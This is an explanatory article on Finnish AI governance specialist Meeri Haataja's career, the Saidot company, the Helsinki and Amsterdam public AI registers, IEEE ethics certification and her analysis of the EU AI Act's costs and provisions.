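# Meeri Haataja: career in AI ethics and founding of Saidot

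## How did Meeri Haataja move from data analytics to AI ethics?

Meeri Haataja is a Finnish data and analytics specialist who leads Saidot, an AI governance company she co-founded in 2018. She chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2019. In that role she started a campaign in which more than 60 Finnish organisations promised to write ethical principles for their use of AI.

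A few terms recur in her work. AI governance means the rules, roles, records and checks by which an organisation decides how to build, buy, use and monitor AI systems. AI transparency means giving the people an AI system affects, or those who oversee it, usable information about its purpose and data, how it works, and who is accountable for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law on the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018.

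### Education and corporate career

Haataja earned an M.Sc. (Econ.) at the Helsinki School of Economics, now part of Aalto University, and started her career as a data scientist in telecommunications. She then worked at Accenture Analytics on data strategies and large AI implementation programmes for media, telecommunications, high-tech and retail companies. Her last employer before Saidot was OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, where she led AI strategy and GDPR implementation.

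This sequence comes from her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society that made her an affiliate in 2019. A later speaker profile, NordTalks' *Meeri Haataja*, gives the same account in almost the same words. Both are probably based on text that she or her company supplied, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither profile contains dates for these jobs or the name of the telecommunications company. In *Tekoälyn käyttö ja eettinen pohdinta suomalaisessa yhteiskunnassa* ("The use of AI and ethical reflection in Finnish society"), slides for a September 2019 seminar on occupational health care, Haataja (2019) wrote that she had "over 18 years" of experience with data, analytics, AI and privacy in large companies. That places the start of her career in 2001 or slightly earlier. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and companies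 had until May 2018 to prepare for it, so she presumably did most of her work on it at OP in those two years. The year of her degree, how long she worked at Accenture and the months she joined and left OP remain unknown.

Her exact title at OP is also uncertain. The journalist Matti Välimäki interviewed her in January 2019 for Finland.fi's *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric* and called her OP's former director of artificial intelligence. Her profiles describe her work there but don't give her title.

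### The question she met at OP

As head of AI strategy at OP, Haataja had to find new uses for customer data, but she was also in charge of implementing GDPR, which restricts such uses. This was harder because OP is a cooperative group, so many of its customers are also its owners. A use of data that helped the company at their expense would be hard to defend to them as either customers or owners.

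Haataja told Finland.fi that at OP she really understood that power and responsibility must go together. She began to ask herself "what it would take for me to convince our owner-customers" that OP always used the data it collected about them for their benefit.

The GDPR gives people the right to check what data an organisation has collected about them, learn how it will use the data and who will have access, and have the data corrected or deleted. A bank can meet every such request and still leave a customer unsure whether a particular model serves the customer's interest or only the bank's. To persuade the customer, the bank would have to explain what the model is for and what it does in terms the customer can follow, and give some reason to believe the explanation. Haataja saw the GDPR as an "exceptionally significant step" and a foundation on which others could build shared ethical practices.

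She also made an economic argument in the same interview, saying that the data economy will not meet people's hopes if citizens and consumers do not trust that companies use AI for human wellbeing. She gave the example of recruitment software that analyses microexpressions, which are brief involuntary facial movements, to judge how well a candidate suits a job. She said this kind of use calls for standards and certificates. Someone has to ask whether such a system discriminates and how to prevent that.

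Haataja is the only source for the story of this turning point, and she told it after founding Saidot, which sells a way to address the question. The story is consistent with how her profiles describe her job at OP.

### Finland's AI programme and its ethics group

Finland was among the first countries to start a national AI programme. Mika Lintilä, the Minister of Economic Affairs, launched it in May 2017 and appointed a steering group to prepare a proposal, with the goal of making Finland a leading country in applying AI. *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2019), the programme's final report, describes this history. Aalto University gave the same account of the appointment and the goal in *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland’s AI future*, when one of its professors joined the group. The ten members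 came from companies, research institutions and government, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, of the packaging company Huhtamäki, chaired the group.

The steering group's first plan, presented in October 2017, had eight "key actions". They covered business competitiveness, the use of data, faster adoption, expertise, investment, public services, collaboration and Finland's standing as a forerunner, but none was specifically about ethics. The programme later added three more, on the future of work, security, and steering AI in a "trust-based, human-centred direction". The ethics working group, led by Haataja, was responsible for the last of these.

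In its final report, the ministry described the group's added work in general terms, as analyses and recommendations, without printing formal terms of reference. The group thought international debate treated ethics as opposed to innovation. According to the report, it set itself the goal of challenging that view and putting AI accountability on the agenda of every company that developed or used AI in Finland. It therefore addressed itself mainly to companies.

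The ethics group's membership matched that choice. Four of its nine members besides Haataja came from companies: the data consultancy Dain Studios, the health-care provider Terveystalo, the forest-products company Stora Enso and the retailer Kesko. The others came from the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, the city of Porvoo, the Turku AI Society and a firm named Pro Sophia. No consumer or civil-rights organisation had a seat in the group, though trade unions had seats in the programme's sub-group on work.

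When Haataja took the chair is unclear, but she held it in January 2019, when Finland.fi reported that she was already running Saidot. The Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment|

 listed her under Saidot as well, both as chair of the ethics group and as an ordinary member of the sub-group on data and the platform economy, where another person represented OP. People from business led other sub-groups too: Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto chaired the one on data, and Mika Vehviläinen of the cargo-handling company Cargotec the one on expertise. Haataja nevertheless had a commercial interest in the subject of her group, since Saidot was developing technology for transparency and accountability in AI. That interest favoured more work on AI ethics in companies. It did not obviously favour voluntary measures over binding ones, because both create demand for such technology.

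### The AI ethics challenge

In October 2018 the group launched its main practical effort, the AI ethics challenge. Haataja initiated it, according to her Berkman Klein Center profile, while the ministry credited the group as a whole. According to Digia, a Finnish software company that took part, companies that joined committed to writing ethical principles for their use of AI. Each company wrote its own, and the group published materials to help them start. Neither Digia nor the ministry mentioned any minimum content, deadline or penalty.

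According to the same profile, Haataja engaged "more than 70 organizations". The ministry gave slightly lower figures, with "more than 66" companies and organisations in one passage and 66 companies in another. Its list of participants on 11 March 2019 has 67 names. Organisations that joined late could explain the difference, but the ministry's list does not confirm this.

The ministry's only explanation for why so many joined was that the challenge brought together companies interested in the ethical application of AI. Many are IT and consulting firms, such as CGI, Futurice, Reaktor and Solita, which may have joined partly because a public promise of ethical AI helps sell their services. Personal networks may also have helped, since Haataja's former employers OP and Accenture joined, as did Saidot and the companies or corporate groups of four members of the ethics group. Several public bodies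 also joined, including the social insurance institution Kela, the Tax Administration and the City of Espoo, although the group had addressed the challenge to companies.

Some participants soon published their work. On 17 October 2018, Tieto (2018) announced AI ethics guidelines for its employees, a certification scheme, and new posts for AI ethics and transparency engineers and AI trainers. These measures went well beyond a statement of principles. Tieto announced them in the same month as the launch, so it had probably begun the work earlier, and only part of the credit belongs to the challenge.

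Digia published four principles on 7 March, apparently in 2019:

- **Openness and responsibility:** Digia and its customers describe what an algorithm is for, what material they collect and why.
- **Transparency:** Digia helps customers to determine how accurate the underlying data is and to trace the grounds for a decision. It also wants people to understand when AI makes the decision and when it only gives a recommendation to a human.
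- **Assessability of impacts:** Digia supports customers in responsible use and points out the effects of choices in its own work.
- **Respect for privacy:** Digia protects personal data in line with the law and with the principles of its customers and partners.

An outsider could test parts of this, for example by asking for the description of a given algorithm. The third principle is much harder to test, and the fourth largely restates duties Digia already had under the GDPR. In *The Tax Administration's principles for responsible use of AI*, the Finnish Tax Administration, one of the public bodies, ties its use of AI to the values of good administration and to its own ethical principles. The challenge may have partly influenced the current text, but this is uncertain.

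A little more than three months after the launch, the programme surveyed the companies about how the challenge had affected their operations. All that replied said they had started to create principles, and many planned to apply them outside Finland. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment concluded from this that the challenge had affected international operations. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the ministry did not state how many companies replied, those that had done nothing had little reason to answer, and plans to apply principles abroad do not show an effect there. The ministry also described no outside check of whether any company finished its principles or changed an AI system because of them.

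### What the programme recommended on ethics

The March 2019 final report mentioned in Haataja's profile is that of the whole programme, although the profile's wording could also refer to the working group. Siina Raskulla dates its publication to 14 March 2019 in *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet* ("The ethical dimensions of Finland's AI programme 2017–2019"). The English edition followed on 12 June.

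The chapter on ethics contains six recommendations. Finland should become an international testbed for putting AI ethics into practice, set up a national ethics council for technology, and help citizens assess AI. It should also encourage industries to regulate themselves, fund long-term interdisciplinary research on AI's effects on society, and continue its international cooperation. The chapter's main argument is that uncertainty about how laws and ethical principles apply to AI slows its use in Finland, so clear rules would build trust and help growth. Haataja made a similar argument about the data economy.

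The steering group's list of measures for the next 12 months included the proposals for ethical self-regulation and for applying ethical principles in AuroraAI, a project for AI-supported public services. It left out the proposed ethics council, which would have been the only new institution with a standing responsibility for AI ethics.

Raskulla, who teaches administrative science at Tampere University, acknowledged that ethics was more prominent in the final report than in the 2017 plans, but she still judged the programme to be centred on the economy. Its ethical recommendations were much more abstract than its concrete economic ones. She counted the ethics challenge among several voluntary measures designed to avoid restricting markets and innovation. She also asked which goals would give way if ethical and economic ones conflicted. The ministry had written about finding a balance, which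 does not answer that question.

Raskulla's other main objection was that the programme used "human-centred" as nearly a synonym for "customer-oriented", and so treated people mainly as workers, entrepreneurs and customers. She was writing about the programme, not Haataja, but her objection is also relevant to the question from OP about what a company owes its customers. Trust in a supplier is a poor model for a person's relationship with the tax office, because someone who receives an automated tax decision cannot go to another tax office the way a dissatisfied customer can change banks.

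By September 2019 Haataja was describing herself as the group's previous chair. In her slides for a talk that month on public authorities, she wrote, "Without transparency we have no means to monitor any other ethics principles", and she applied this argument to authorities' use of power through algorithmic decisions. She argued that citizens need plain explanations and further detail on request, officials who operate a system need more than the plain explanations, and independent auditors need full disclosure. She also called for an independent body to oversee algorithms in the Finnish public sector, which went well beyond the self-regulation expected of companies under the challenge a year earlier.

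## How did Saidot begin, and what were its public AI registers?

Haataja co-founded Saidot in 2018, the same year she started the AI ethics challenge, which asked companies to write principles. Saidot's business was to help organisations document particular AI systems and show the documentation to outsiders.

*Saidot controls the risks of AI technology*, a MyHelsinki business profile written while the EU was preparing its AI law, describes Saidot's early product. Companies could use it to keep a register of their AI applications and their risks, and to open an application to evaluation by customers, employees and, in future, the authorities. The software was still in beta, and Saidot was developing it with customers, including the City of Helsinki. The profile is not an independent assessment, because the city also promotes local companies through MyHelsinki.

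Haataja told MyHelsinki that technology can do a lot of good but that "blind faith does not work". She thinks AI needs quality controllers, and that its makers need to be open about how it works and what its limits are. Her view builds on the question she had at OP about how to convince customers.

It is unclear how many people founded Saidot. Haataja called herself "CEO & Co-Founder" in her 2019 seminar slides, and her Berkman Klein Center and NordTalks profiles use the same title. MyHelsinki also mentions "founders" with experience in AI development and data protection. Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation* (2023) and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) call her "founder". "Co-Founder" is more likely to be accurate, because she used it herself a year after the founding. None of these sources names another founder. Veera Siivonen, whom Tech.eu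 pictured beside Haataja, was chief commercial officer and partner.

### The case for transparency and the 2019 project

In her September 2019 slides, Haataja made every other ethical principle depend on transparency. An authority may promise non-discrimination, for example, but outsiders can check whether its system treats applicants equally only if they know that the system exists, what data it uses and how it performs for different groups.

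She also argued on legal grounds that when an algorithm shapes an official decision, the openness required of public authorities should extend to the algorithm. She quoted the Finnish constitution, under which public power must have a basis in law and official documents are public unless a statute restricts access for compelling reasons. She also quoted the openness act, whose purpose includes letting people monitor how authorities use public power and money. The issue was already practical in Finland, since her slides mention 39 automation projects at almost twenty agencies in a 2018 Ministry of Finance funding round.

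Haataja described transparency as a means for oversight. This explains her call for an independent oversight body, since published information changes little unless someone has the job and the authority to act on it.

By then Saidot was working on a standard form for this information with the cities of Espoo and Helsinki, the benefits agency Kela, the Ministry of Justice and the innovation fund Sitra. The members of the project, called Citizen Trust Through AI Transparency, set out to define what citizens have a right to know about public-sector AI and to write guidelines for telling them, in a form that other countries could adopt. Saidot had a commercial stake in the outcome. The same slides advertised its platform, which included registers for algorithmic systems, and a common standard would make the platform easier to sell to multiple authorities.

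The draft model set out four levels of disclosure to meet the differing needs of citizens, officials and auditors. Two were for citizens, covering what an authority tells them unasked and what it adds on request. Separate levels help because a text short enough for most residents to read leaves out much of what an auditor needs, and few residents could use the auditor's file. The model also divided the information into twelve categories.

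| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Purpose and impact | Why the system exists, how the authority uses it, and its effects on people and society |
| Accountability | Who owns the system and which organisation and civil servants answer for it |
| Oversight | Whether independent third parties have reviewed, tested or audited it |
| Technical architecture | The wider technical system, key integrations, and safety and security processes |
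| Input datasets | How the authority collects the data and which variables the system uses |
| Model and performance | How the system processes data and how accurate its predictions are |
| Output datasets | What the system produces, who has access to it and for what use |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | How the system addresses discrimination, with the results of bias tests |
| Explainability | Why the system makes one prediction and not another |
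| Human operator | What the operator does, and the operator's training and instructions |
| Citizen rights | How to learn more and how to exercise GDPR rights |
| Privacy and data protection | Privacy policies and any privacy impact assessments |

Systems were also classified by level of automation and level of impact. The first separated systems that make decisions from those that support an expert, and the second allowed stricter transparency requirements for systems with larger effects. Haataja presented all of this as a preliminary model for open consultation.

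### The launch in Helsinki and Amsterdam

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their AI registers on 28 September 2020, at an internet policy summit that the European Commission and the city of Amsterdam helped to organise. They were the first cities in the world to open one, according to The Next Web (2020). An AI register is a searchable public list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with a standard description of each. Amsterdam called its own an algorithm register.

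New York had set up a task force in 2017 to document and assess the city's automated decision systems. Its members later complained that they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies used, VentureBeat reported. Helsinki and Amsterdam published such information themselves.

Saidot supplied the technology for the registers, and the cities published them. Cities Today described the company as the registers' implementer, and Haataja and her co-authors wrote that its AI transparency platform "enabled" both. Helsinki's City Executive Office administered that city's site, according to the City of Helsinki's *English Accessibility Notice*.

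Both registers opened as beta versions, with eight systems in total. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and a model that estimates the probability of an illegal holiday rental. The entries described the training data, how the system was used, the role of humans, and how the city had assessed bias and risk. They also gave the name, department and contact details of a responsible person. Residents could send feedback.

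Amsterdam and Helsinki defined AI differently. Amsterdam's definition covered software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or give advice. Helsinki also included simpler programs that the public might think of as AI, a spokesperson told the newsletter The Batch. This difference makes it hard to compare the two registers by counting entries.

Amsterdam intended its register to eventually cover all the city's algorithms, but no rule required departments to take part. "For now, government agencies are doing it voluntarily", Haataja said in The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*, and she said they did so to build and keep citizens' trust.

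She explained the idea at more length in a 2020 white paper, *Public AI Registers*, with Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio, a project manager for data and AI at the City of Helsinki. In the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the three describe a register as a standardised, searchable and archivable way to document the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm, from its development until its operator dismantles it. They asked governments to cover eight aspects of every algorithmic system:

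- what the system is for and how it affects people
- who is accountable for it
- which datasets it uses
- how it processes the data
- how it avoids discrimination
- how humans oversee it
- what risks it carries and what the authority does to reduce them
- how far its results can be explained

This is a shorter form of the 2019 draft. It reduces the four technical categories to datasets and data processing, gives risks their own heading, and drops the headings for citizen rights, privacy and independent review. An authority could still report an audit under risks, but nothing in the list prompts it to. The omission is odd because Haataja had argued a year earlier that the point of transparency was oversight.

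### An entry in detail: illegal holiday rentals

Amsterdam's executive board approved a trial of the holiday-rental model in February 2020, as DutchNews' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020) reported. Marnix Bolkestein, head of the city's housing supervision department, hoped the model would reduce the staff needed to find suspicious homes and leave more time for inspections. His department already analysed the same information by hand.

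The entry, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, is now in the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register and may differ from the text that Amsterdam first published on Saidot's platform. According to the entry, residents may let a home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. The model estimates the risk that a rental is illegal only after a neighbour or a rental platform reports a suspected breach, and staff use the estimate to decide which reports to investigate first.

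It draws on three kinds of data. The population register supplies the occupants' names, dates of birth, and the dates they moved in or out. The buildings register supplies the type of home, floor area and number of rooms, among other things. Cases from the past five years supply the content of each report, whether it was made anonymously, what inspectors found and how the case ended.

The model is a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from past cases and averages their estimates. Each tree sorts a case by questions about the data, such as how large the home is. A tree with too many layers fits the old cases closely but predicts new ones badly, so the developers studied how many layers to allow. A second method, SHAP, then calculates how much each piece of information raised or lowered the estimate for a particular address. If the average estimate were 20% and the estimate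 for one address were 50%, the contributions would add up to 30 percentage points. The employee sees these contributions next to the estimate.

Officials still decide whether anyone has broken the rules, after a preliminary investigation, a field visit and a discussion of the file. Amsterdam admits in the entry that the model has "a substantial influence" on the order in which staff deal with reports. To keep staff from trusting the model too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and held workshops.

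Of the white paper's eight aspects, the entry covers purpose, datasets, data processing and human oversight well. It is weaker on matters a resident might complain about. It has no accuracy figure or bias test result, although the older cases began with reports from neighbours and platforms, and a model trained on them could reproduce any pattern in whom neighbours choose to report. The fields for impact assessment and for the considerations behind using the model are empty, though the entry links to a separate document on the assessment. The contact is a general e-mail address. SHAP's explanation is for the employee, and the entry does not mention giving it to the resident.

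The entry lists the model's start date as July 2022 and its status as "Out of use", but gives no end date or reason. It describes how the model worked in some detail but has no information on whether it worked well.

### Objections and later evidence

Within a month of the launch, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He preferred their ordinary subject matter, parking and maintenance reports, to what he considered pointless speculation about superintelligence. He thought the cities could easily add systems to them and other cities could copy the model. He also approved of the partnership with Saidot, because city administrators know their services well but often lack the technical expertise to turn that knowledge into a public service.

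Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on digital technology in the Netherlands, replied to him in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They thought the registers left out the systems that mattered most. The Dutch state had used automated systems to detect welfare fraud. A court stopped one of them, SyRI, on human-rights grounds, and in 2021 the government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Neither register covered welfare or policing, and Cath and Jansen doubted that either ever would. Amsterdam's parking entry was also incomplete, covering the city's own scanning vehicles but not the commercial ones on the same streets.

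They called the entries largely uncontentious. That description fits the chatbots and the library system better than the holiday-rental model, which used personal data to rank reports about residents' homes for investigation. Their prediction has proved only partly correct. *Municipality of Amsterdam*, the city's page in the national Algorithm Register, now includes "Smart check", a tool that helps staff decide which applications for living-cost support to investigate. The register also has an entry on preventing burglaries in Utrecht. Sensitive systems can therefore appear in a register, but their presence does not show that the register is complete.

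Cath and Jansen also found that Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage between January and August 2021, including one for a system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. The page for that system still existed, but visitors would no longer come across it, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. The register therefore did not meet the white paper's own standard of an archivable record.

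Floridi and his critics disagreed most directly about whether publication changes official behaviour. Floridi thought the possibility of being watched would affect what officials did, whether or not anyone read the registers. Cath and Jansen answered that watching those in power is often not enough to hold them to account. That work usually falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists, who had been investigating Dutch algorithms before the registers existed and doubted that the entries would tell them enough. Cath and Jansen used the term "ethics theater" for praising visible but limited transparency while ignoring who holds power.

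The best evidence on this comes from Esther Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, from public bodies that build registers and from the oversight authorities and watchdogs meant to use them. She found that public bodies disclosed selectively and that the watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. She also found signs that having to fill in a register could discipline organisations into using algorithms more responsibly. She concluded that registers are not currently a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations themselves.

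Cath and Jansen were right that registers did little for the people who scrutinise government. Floridi's guess that publication might influence officials anyway has some support, although interviews can show only that such an effect is plausible. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, similarly said that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own algorithms, though she was speaking about her own employer's policy.

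There is less evidence for the claim that registers build citizens' trust, which Haataja gave as the cities' motive and Rautio also made at the launch. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) listed it among theoretical expectations, citing Haataja and her co-authors. Nieuwenhuizen later interviewed organisations, so those interviews cannot show whether residents trust a city more because it has a register. Floridi himself doubted that openness would be enough. He wanted feedback with "real teeth" and a role for residents in planning a system before the city built it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, make a related case for transparency that people can understand and act on. The holiday-rental entry falls short of that standard because it gives residents no way to contest a risk estimate.

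Cath and Jansen's more basic objection was that a city registers a system after deciding to use it, so a register can make the use of AI seem normal and leave out whether the city should use it at all. Better entries would not solve this problem. Amsterdam says this discussion belongs outside the register. In 2020 it developed a governance framework with checks for privacy, bias and legality, and the first of its quality criteria is whether the city should want the system. This division is reasonable, but residents can follow the discussion only if the register publishes the outcome, and that field is blank in the holiday-rental entry.

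### The registers by 2026

Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced the city's management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). By April 2026, the national register had more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 government organisations, and the interior ministry aimed to reach 1,600 that year. The ministry had also asked the government's audit service to investigate how consistently organisations fill in their entries. Officials credited Amsterdam's register as an inspiration for the national one but did not mention Saidot, whose role in running Amsterdam's register presumably ended no later than the merger.

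Helsinki's register is still online, but it has grown little. In September 2026 the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries, up from five at launch. Eight are chatbots, one of them out of service, and the ninth is the library system. No description mentions generative AI. The city promises a constantly updated view of all the AI systems it uses in *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, but a complete and current register for a capital city would probably have more than nine entries in 2026.

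It is uncertain whether Saidot still provides the software in Helsinki. The city's introduction to the register, *Get to know AI Register*, links to the 2020 white paper but does not name the company. NordTalks describes both cities as users of Saidot's platform, which is out of date for Amsterdam and unconfirmed for Helsinki.

The idea spread to other public bodies. Saidot helped build a register for the Scottish public sector, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches*, and cities in the Eurocities network developed a shared standard for describing algorithms, according to the Public Buyers Community. In Finland, Kela (2026) published its own register in February 2026, more than six years after it joined Haataja's transparency project. Kela said the register covers every AI application it uses, including its chatbots, a system that prepares attachments for benefit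 staff and a language model that analyses customer feedback. None of these three examples decides who receives a benefit. Kela aims to use AI as much as possible by 2035, including in benefit decisions.

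## What has she done in standards, research and EU policy?

By October 2018, the month of the AI ethics challenge, Haataja was chairing the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), run by IEEE, a global engineering association that develops technical standards. In certification, an independent assessor compares an AI system with fixed criteria, whereas an organisation that uses an AI system writes its own register entry, which nobody outside has to check.

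### Certification at IEEE

IEEE launched ECPAIS to create a certification process and marks that organisations could earn for their AI products, systems and services. The programme started with transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. Haataja said easily identifiable marks from a trusted organisation would signal reliability and safety to the public. She chaired the programme, and its founding members included her company Saidot, her former employer Accenture, the cities of Vienna and Espoo, and Finland's Ministry of Finance.

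In March 2020, IEEE (2020) announced that the first phase had produced three sets of criteria, one for each topic. Haataja, still the chair, invited "first movers and innovators" to apply them. In the second phase, participants would try the criteria in particular industries, and IEEE planned to offer consultation and a quality mark from autumn 2020.

ECPAIS became IEEE's CertifAIEd programme. Ali Hessami, the programme's vice chair, listed the "three original ECPAIS Certification Criteria suites" as part of CertifAIEd in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (2024). CertifAIEd had since added criteria for privacy and responsible governance. An organisation that wants the CertifAIEd mark first makes an enquiry. Its system then goes through ethical profiling, which adapts the general criteria to the sector and use, and is assessed against them.

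IEEE (2022) published the transparency criteria as a specification. They consist of six factors that support transparency and three that work against it. One supporting factor is whether users learn immediately that they are dealing with a machine they might mistake for a person. The opposing factors include fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets. The criteria place duties on developers, operators and regulators, among others, but none on end users. The specification covers only the top level of a three-level set, and IEEE states that it is not an IEEE standard.

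Haataja's role in this was probably more organisational than technical. IEEE credited the work largely to expert focus groups and their leads, with support from the programme's chair and manager, and she is not among the listed members of the transparency group. It is unclear when she stepped down as chair, but her 2021–2022 Berkman Klein Center profile still lists her in that role.

IEEE now certifies both products and professionals. It quotes a senior Vienna official as saying the city had its software "ethically certified". ECPAIS therefore led to a working service, but Vienna was a founding member, so its certificate is weak evidence of demand elsewhere.

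### The Harvard affiliation and the Helsinki clinic

As an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Haataja planned to focus in 2021–2022 on putting AI transparency into practice and connecting AI ethics with corporate social responsibility. The center now lists her as an alum but gives no end date.

In summer 2021 the center held a three-week AI Policy Research Clinic with Helsinki's Education Division, for which Saidot was a subcontractor. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI* project page, the question was how AI could support pupils' learning, wellbeing and retention in public schools without infringing their rights. The city was planning an application for vocational education. A dozen graduate students worked on it with guidance from Haataja and two city officials, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A New Approach to Experiential Learning* (2021). The graduate students received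 no student data, even anonymised, and Helsinki's ethical guidelines forbade sorting students into categories by their metadata.

*Municipal Stakeholder Engagement Strategies for Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (de Castro e Silva, Ly and colleagues, 2021) proposes a steering committee and working groups, with members from inside and outside the city, that would turn ethical and human-rights principles into decisions about particular tools. It also includes a matrix linking each principle to its risks, the people affected and ways to involve them. Its mock-ups for Helsinki's AI register include a place for residents to comment and another for oversight bodies to follow a tool's progress. *The Playbook on participation and accountability in City Challenges* (Drobotowicz, Vidal and colleagues, 2021) adapts a participation method from Catalonia into a four-phase guide that separates essential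 steps from those that are only recommended or depend on circumstances.

Haataja said everyone knew participation mattered in learning analytics, and that the clinic "gave concrete answers on how to do it". The clinic produced designs, but it is unknown whether Helsinki used them. The city's register had no learning-analytics tool in September 2026, so the city either never deployed the application or did not register it.

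### The EU AI Act and its costs

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four risk levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out with examples. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, must meet detailed requirements. The main duty for limited-risk systems is to tell people they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems face no new rules.

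Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider can carry out the assessment itself.

Haataja wrote two papers on the proposal with Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. In the first, of August 2021, Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, examined the Commission's cost estimates for individual organisations and left aside the effect on the whole economy. Their second paper, Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, gives the main figures from the Commission's impact assessment:

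| Cost for a high-risk system | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–7,000 |
| Conformity assessment by an outside body | Provider | €3,000–7,500 |
| Conformity assessment by the provider itself | Provider | €0 |
| Human oversight | Deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year |

The estimates assume a typical AI project costing €170,000. Haataja and Bryson put the cost of meeting the requirements at 4–5% of that sum, although €6,000–7,000 is closer to 3.5–4%. The figure for outside assessment also assumes that the provider already has an audited quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction. Haataja and Bryson found most of the estimates reasonable and in line with their practical experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if the EU required outside assessment for more systems.

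Mueller (2021) gave a much larger figure in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. The paper estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Haataja and Bryson called the center "a high-profile US lobbyist" and objected that it had overlooked that the Commission's impact assessment left out some of the cost categories in the study behind it.

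CEPS, the Brussels think tank that produced the study with two partners, replied to the center a month later. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) confirmed that the center had confused the two documents. It also identified two larger errors. First, the center had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, but the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Second, the 17% applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already. Correcting the first error alone would reduce the €31 billion estimate to roughly €3 billion, if high-risk systems cost about as much as others.

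CEPS was defending its own work, but anyone can check its main correction against the text of the proposal. The center had a better case on small companies. It said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS answered that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that a company that already had one would not pay the full amount. For a start-up without such a system, the first product could therefore cost far more than the table suggests. All these figures are for the 2021 proposal, and the final Act added more duties.

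### Changes Haataja and Bryson asked for

In their 2022 paper, Haataja and Bryson supported the Act overall and asked for eight changes. They used their strongest language about a loophole in the draft that let each member state decide whether to fine public authorities, calling it "simply unacceptable". Many prohibited and high-risk uses are in the public sector, and they thought an authority that faced no fine would have less reason to supervise its systems properly. Its private supplier would still risk penalties. Article 99 of the Act as adopted in 2024 still lets each member state decide to what extent to fine its public authorities. Their position went against the immediate interest of Saidot's city customers, although fines would also have given those customers more reason to buy compliance software.

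They had more success on data. They considered a requirement for datasets "free of bias" impossible to meet, since even complete data reflects the biases of the world it comes from. They wanted providers to document due diligence and make a proportionate effort instead. The draft actually required data to be "free of errors and complete", with a separate duty to examine it for bias. The adopted Article 10 requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". It also obliges providers to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce bias, which is close to what the two had proposed.

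They pointed out that companies could continue to develop high-risk systems without involving the people affected, a problem the Helsinki clinic had worked on a year earlier. They suggested only that the Commission review whether affected communities had enough say, for example in writing standards. The adopted Act creates an advisory forum that includes civil society and encourages participation through voluntary codes of conduct, but it places no general duty on providers to consult the people a high-risk system will affect.

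The other five requests had mixed results:

| What Haataja and Bryson wanted | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A statement that all AI and other software is a product under product law | No such general statement, but a separate EU directive of 2024 makes software a product for liability purposes |
| A definition of AI by its uses and results | Drops the draft's list of techniques and defines AI by how a system infers outputs from inputs |
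| GDPR compliance as a requirement for high-risk systems | Providers must declare GDPR compliance if the system processes personal data |
| A clear choice between banning and regulating police use of remote biometric identification | Keeps a ban on real-time use in public places, with exceptions |
| Clearer rules on how duties grow with a small company's reach, and access to compliance tools | Simpler documentation and priority access to test environments for small companies, but no scale based on the number of people affected |

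The Act also replaces the draft's "user" with "deployer", a change Haataja and Bryson had recommended to avoid confusion with end users. None of these matches shows that the paper influenced the law. The two acknowledged that the EU's data protection authorities had already made several of the same points.

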